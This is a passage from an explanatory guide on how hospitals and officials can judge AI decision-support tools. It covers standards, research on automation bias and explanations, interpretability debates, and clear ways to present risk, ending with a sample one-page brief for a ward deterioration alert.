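| Taxonomy | Public consultation until 16 July |
| Risk management; cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Logging | Public consultation until 20 August |
| Computer vision | Consultation finished, with a new vote to follow |
| Bias; data quality and governance | With the Commission, with consultation expected in September |

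None of the standards had been published by then, so none could give a provider the presumption of compliance. After a consultation, the drafters must address the comments, hold a vote and publish the text, and the Commission must decide whether to cite it. Standards on bias and data quality only reached consultation in September 2026, which leaves little time to complete these steps before December 2027.

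The standard closest to completion is also about management. It should help a provider organise its work, but a hospital could not use it to check whether an alert is accurate. The logging standard is the first part of a wider framework. The planned second part, on accuracy and robustness, was not on the Danish list, so providers may have to decide for themselves what Article 15 requires, at least at first. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider can show compliance with other evidence.

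In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). It advises organisations to set up governance, understand how they will use a system, measure its risks and manage them. The section on measurement recommends documenting the tests and involving people who did not develop the system, but leaves the choice of measures to the organisation. NIST does not certify that organisations follow the framework, so a supplier that says it is "aligned with NIST" may have done all of this or very little.

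NIST has since begun more detailed work. In 2025 it started writing "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with public comments and offers to standards bodies as a starting point. One covers testing and another covers how to document models and datasets. In January 2026 it published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. Buyers can take questions from these texts, but suppliers can't be certified against a zero draft.

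## Presenting the result to the person who decides

Even when a hospital buys a well-tested alert with accurate documentation, nurses may make poor decisions by following the alert when it is wrong or ignoring it when it is right. Researchers call the first mistake automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt, and the second automation neglect. Experiments have found both, even within a single profession.

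### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms and was shown suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct in order to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

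| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong, so a hospital can't count on senior staff to catch a product's errors. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the figures don't measure how often a real product would mislead anyone.

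Radiologists have also made the opposite mistake of relying too little on a model. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The model ranked patients better than 78% of them did, but they gave its output so little weight that seeing it did not improve their average accuracy.

Judges may also give risk scores little weight. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which risk scores did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have made the decisions worse, so neglecting the score did little harm. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

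*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The loss was small (0.23 standard deviations) and concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a credit committee does. Tasks such as writing showed signs of a gain.

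The result depended mainly on who was better to begin with. In one set of experiments, people and a model classified hotel reviews as real or fake, and birds by species:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Bird species | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. People who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling the model, so their changes make the result worse. Asking someone to check a model's output is therefore a safeguard only if that person has information the model lacks. A ward nurse has such information because she can see the patient, but an official who has only the same 15 fields of data as the model may not.

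Even a well-informed reviewer may miss errors that appear only across many cases. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, reports that they were as likely to follow a system not designed to be fair as one that was. This is unsurprising, since a loan officer sees one applicant at a time and discrimination often shows up only in the totals, so someone has to count the results for each group.

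### Whether explanations help people catch errors

One possible remedy is to show people why the model gave its answer. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 trial in the medical journal JAMA, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The AI predictions they saw came from either a normal model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

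| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

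Those explanations came from a separate method applied to a complex model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a model simple enough to show in full. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some also saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom.

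People who saw a short version of the formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more likely to follow the model when it was right. One of the apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who could not. The extra numbers probably distracted them from the odd combination of rooms.

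Two changes removed this disadvantage. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth, a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. Both changes are easy to copy. A committee can record its view of a loan before opening the score, and software can warn staff when a patient is unlike those in the training data.

Recording a view before seeing the AI output may reduce the overall benefit, though. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI output together. They measured overall performance, whereas Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a prior estimate helped with rare, large errors. Judging first makes most sense where one large error would do serious harm and there is time to think.

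More recent work suggests that added detail mostly makes people follow advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice based on each type of data, with explanations. The added detail raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, but this drop may be due to chance.

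If both changes are real, the fuller display helps overall only when more than about 47% of the AI's advice is correct, because the gain is 9.6 points on correct advice and the loss is 8.4 points on wrong advice. A developer who tests a display with a very accurate model could conclude that it improves judgment when it only makes people agree with the model more often.

### Explanations that can be checked

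Some explanations seem to improve diagnostic accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The gains were smaller and not statistically significant for a diagnosis with little or no explanation (5 points) and for a ranked list of five possible diagnoses (2.5 points).

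The ranked list was the most misleading format, although it looks like good practice because doctors are taught to consider alternatives. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time with the ranked list, compared with 25% to 31% with the other two formats.

Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from more accurate answers. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues considered only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant, though this restriction also removed cases where the format could matter most.

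A radiologist can check a written argument against what she knows about a disease, but a highlighted patch on an X-ray gives her little reasoning to check. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding highlighted images raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

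People may also need to find out whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did about 0.3 standard deviations better, though the data were also consistent with no gain. None of the experiments had varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

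A hospital can provide this feedback cheaply by giving each ward a monthly list of its alerts and what happened next, including the patients the alert missed. If the list left out those patients, nurses would see mostly false alarms and might learn to ignore the alert. A credit committee could practise on old applications whose outcomes are known.

### Advice from language models

Access to a language model did little to improve doctors' diagnoses in one trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either their usual resources alone or those resources plus a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

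Training does not fully protect doctors from a model's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult GPT-4o about six invented patients, and about 70% chose to. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice available to half of the physicians, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

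Later experiments found larger benefits, but also signs of the same danger. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with an assistant listening and suggesting diagnoses, and 62.3% of the time without it. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

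Their study also shows why counting the wrong suggestions people accept is a poor way to measure automation bias. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, but doctors who had not seen it also gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, because the case was misleading for people too. The effect of the advice is the 17-point difference, which could be due to chance in a study this small.

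The risk may be smaller in ordinary practice than these tests suggest. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about whether doctors would notice errors, because the trial did not include deliberately wrong advice.

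GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now well behind the best models, and newer ones would probably give better advice on the same cases. However, a doctor who sees a mistake in one of every five answers has a reason to check them, but may stop checking if the rate falls to one in 200. A more accurate model can therefore improve decisions overall while making each of its errors more likely to go unnoticed.

### Must a decision-maker understand the model?

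Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can understand from the start, instead of black boxes, which are too complicated to understand or kept secret by their owners. Explaining a black box afterwards does not solve the problem, in Rudin's view, because the explanation is a second, simpler model. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make it unnecessary, and one that doesn't is sometimes wrong about how the decision was made.

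Rudin also disputes that clarity requires giving up accuracy, especially when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and past convictions. One example is a three-line rule that predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, whose formula is secret. A defendant could check the three facts and object to the use of age, and a typing error would be easy to spot.

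*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also doubts that a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box. It gives the example of the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US government's air quality index with a company's secret model. Rudin reports that this model rated the air as good while residents were finding ash on their cars.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued against insisting that medical models be interpretable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing why it works. They rely on trials to show whether a treatment works. Many plausible medical explanations have also turned out to be false, so demanding an explanation can lead doctors to favour a convincing story over an effective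 treatment. London argued that a model needs proof of accuracy in a clearly defined task, and that requiring interpretability as well could deny patients a more accurate diagnosis.

The experiments are evidence against a common argument for interpretable models, that their users will catch mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the kind of model Rudin recommends, and it made laypeople worse at noticing a large error. But the study also supports a different argument for such models, that a validator, who has time to look and no patient waiting, could find faults by reading the formula. The researchers knew the model would be wrong about a three-bathroom apartment because they could see how much the formula added for each bathroom.

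The experiments also pose a problem for London's position, because a good record is an average over past cases, and the clinicians misled by the biased model needed to know whether it was wrong about the patient in front of them. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a hospital's new scanner may change a model's inputs but doesn't change a pill. The hip-fracture model that had learned from the type of scanner had a respectable record until someone tested it differently.

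Both sides want models to be tested, and they mostly disagree about what to do when the simple model is less accurate. For decisions about loans, benefits and reoffending, a buyer should ask for the best simple model's results on the same test and choose that model if the difference is negligible. For X-rays or free text, a simple model may be much worse, and London's argument is stronger. In both cases, the validator needs to understand the model as far as possible, while the decision-maker mainly needs to understand its record and its limits. US law requires more for some products. Clinical software can avoid FDA regulation only if professionals can review the basis for its recommendations.

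People affected by a decision have a separate claim to an explanation, because an average error rate would not help them correct a mistake in their own record.

### Counts instead of percentages

The way an analyst states a risk also affects what people understand. An analyst could describe the ward alert like this: "2% of patients deteriorate. The alert catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others." A manager who wants to know how many alerts are right has to combine three percentages of different groups. The same facts are easier to use as counts:

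> Of 1,000 patients, 20 deteriorate, and 16 of those 20 have an alert. Of the 980 who stay well, 98 also have an alert. So 16 of the 114 alerts are for patients who deteriorate.

In 1998, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors problems about medical tests, with the figures shown as percentages or as counts. The doctors answered correctly 10% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with counts. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, which covered many kinds of participants, found a rise from about 4% to 24%. Most people still got the answer wrong with counts, so the analyst should also state the answer.

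Counts such as "16 in 1,000" have the greatest advantage over percentages when a reader would otherwise have to combine several rates. When Woloshin and Schwartz gave US adults simple tables of a drug's benefits and harms in 2011, people understood percentages slightly better than counts. Analysts should keep the denominator the same throughout, because "16 in 1,000" and "1 in 10" are hard to compare at a glance.

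### Ranges and fixed meanings for words

Analysts sometimes leave out a range for fear of looking unsure. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested how stating uncertainty affects trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. A numerical range reduced trust in the figure only slightly, and by less than a vague statement that the true number could be higher or lower. Analysts should therefore tell a manager that about 14 in 100 alerts are right, "plausibly 12 to 16", rather than that the figure "is subject to uncertainty". A range is useful only if it contains the true value about as often as stated. The AI agents whose 80% ranges held the true value less than half the time would have misled anyone who relied on them.

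People interpret words for probability differently. In an early survey of 240 US intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, respondents broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers consistently took the expressions to mean lower probabilities than the analysts did, so a warning could seem milder to the official who received it than the analyst intended.

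US intelligence agencies now have fixed meanings for such words. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, comes from the office that oversees those agencies. Analysts who express a probability in words must use one of these terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
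| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, which is how well founded the judgment is. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A minister might read: "The new benefit will probably cost more than £2 billion. We have low confidence in this judgment because it relies on one survey from 2019." If the analyst instead wrote "we are fairly confident that it will probably cost more", the minister would have to guess which words described doubt about the cost and which described doubt about the evidence.

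A fixed scale works only if readers know it. Budescu and colleagues studied a similar scale, used in international climate reports, with people in 24 countries. Readers tended to interpret the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the scale's definitions, and their interpretations improved when the numbers appeared beside the words. An analyst should therefore write "likely (55–80%)" every time rather than rely on a table at the back.

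The ICD 203 scale is a poor fit for the ward alert. A patient with an alert has a 14% chance of deteriorating, which is "very unlikely" on that scale. The label could lead a nurse not to check on the patient, even though the patient's risk is seven times the ward average. For uncommon but serious events, a count with a comparison is safer: "14 in 100 patients with an alert deteriorate, compared with 2 in 100 on the ward as a whole."

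### A one-page brief for the ward alert

The UK Statistics Authority's *Communicating with Non-Experts When Using Machine Learning Techniques to Ensure Transparency* advises analysts to give decision-makers a short summary of the findings, methods, limitations and policy implications. For the ward alert, this summary could fit on one page. The timing figure below is invented, like the rest of the example, but the NEWS figures follow the proportions in the real comparison with eCART.

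| Deterioration alert, version 2.1, threshold 60 | |
|---|---|
| **Use** | When an alert appears for an adult on a general ward, the patient's nurse goes to the bedside within 15 minutes and takes a full set of observations. Four-hourly rounds continue. |
| **Evidence** | The alert ran with its scores hidden for 10,000 adults at two district hospitals, January to June 2026. Nobody has tested whether it saves lives. |
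| **Errors per 1,000 patients** | 20 deteriorate: the alert catches 16 and misses 4. 980 stay well: 98 get a false alert. About 14 in 100 alerts are right (plausibly 12 to 16). |
| **Gain over current practice** | 10 of the 16 true alerts come at least an hour before a round would have raised concern. NEWS also catches 16, but with 178 alerts instead of 114. |
| **Known failures** | High risk percentages on the screen are too high: of 100 patients shown as "30%", 15 deteriorate. Late observations delay alerts. Nobody has tested it on wards that use paper records. |
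| **Who checked** | Hospital staff with no ties to the supplier counted the outcomes. A university statistician on a fixed fee checked the figures. (Name and phone number.) |
| **When to disregard it** | If a patient looks ill, act even if there is no alert. Do not use it for children, intensive care or choosing treatment. Do not rely on it if the latest observations are more than four hours old or the screen shows another version. |
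| **Who can switch it off** | The medical director, or the senior nurse on duty at night. |

The brief leaves out the AUC and the model's inner workings, which the manager can find in the model card. It also leaves out net benefit, because the analyst can calculate it and report whether the alert is worth using. Nurses need only the rows on use, errors, failures and when to disregard the alert, preferably on a card they can carry.

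Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues advise designers to test what people do with a display instead of trusting intuition. The hospital can do this in an afternoon by giving the brief to ten nurses and asking them how many of the next 100 alerts will be right, and what they would do about a grey, sweating patient with no alert. If several answer "80" to the first question, the wording needs to change before the alert goes live.

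### Questions for the analyst

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask about an AI tool, beginning with which decision it changes. The table below draws on that list and adds questions for one-off analyses. The last column gives answers that should stop a decision until someone provides a better answer.

| Question | A usable answer | An answer that should stop the decision |
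|---|---|---|
| What will we do differently because of this? | "A nurse will visit within 15 minutes" | "It will support decision-making" |
| Whom did you test it on? | "10,000 ward patients at two hospitals this year" | "It's fully validated" |
| What exactly does it predict? | "Death or intensive care within 24 hours" | "Patients at risk" |
| How many people does it miss, and how many does it wrongly flag? | "4 and 98 in every 1,000" | "It's 90% accurate" |
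| What did you compare it with? | "NEWS, on the same patients" | "There's nothing else like it" |
| What happens to the people it gets wrong? | "Rounds continue, so staff see missed patients within four hours" | "A human always has the final say", if that person has no time or information to disagree |
| How many other versions of the analysis did you run? | "Twelve. Here are all the results" | "Only the final one matters" |
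| Who tried to find faults, and what did they find? | A name, a list of faults and what happened to each | "The supplier's team found no problems" |
| Who answers for it if it fails? | The name of someone who has agreed to do so | The supplier names the hospital, and the hospital names the supplier |

"I don't know" is often a good answer. If an analyst admits that nobody has tested the alert on patients over 90, the manager knows where to be careful, and the hospital can exclude those patients or start collecting data on them. A missing fact should stop the decision only when it could change the decision, as the number of false alerts could on a ward with two nurses at night.

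Sometimes a decision cannot wait for the result to be checked. For example, a minister who must set a budget on Thursday may have a costing that no second analyst has checked. The minister can still choose an option that would be affordable even if the estimate were badly wrong, set a date to look at it again, and note in the brief that the costing is unchecked so that the next person to use it knows.
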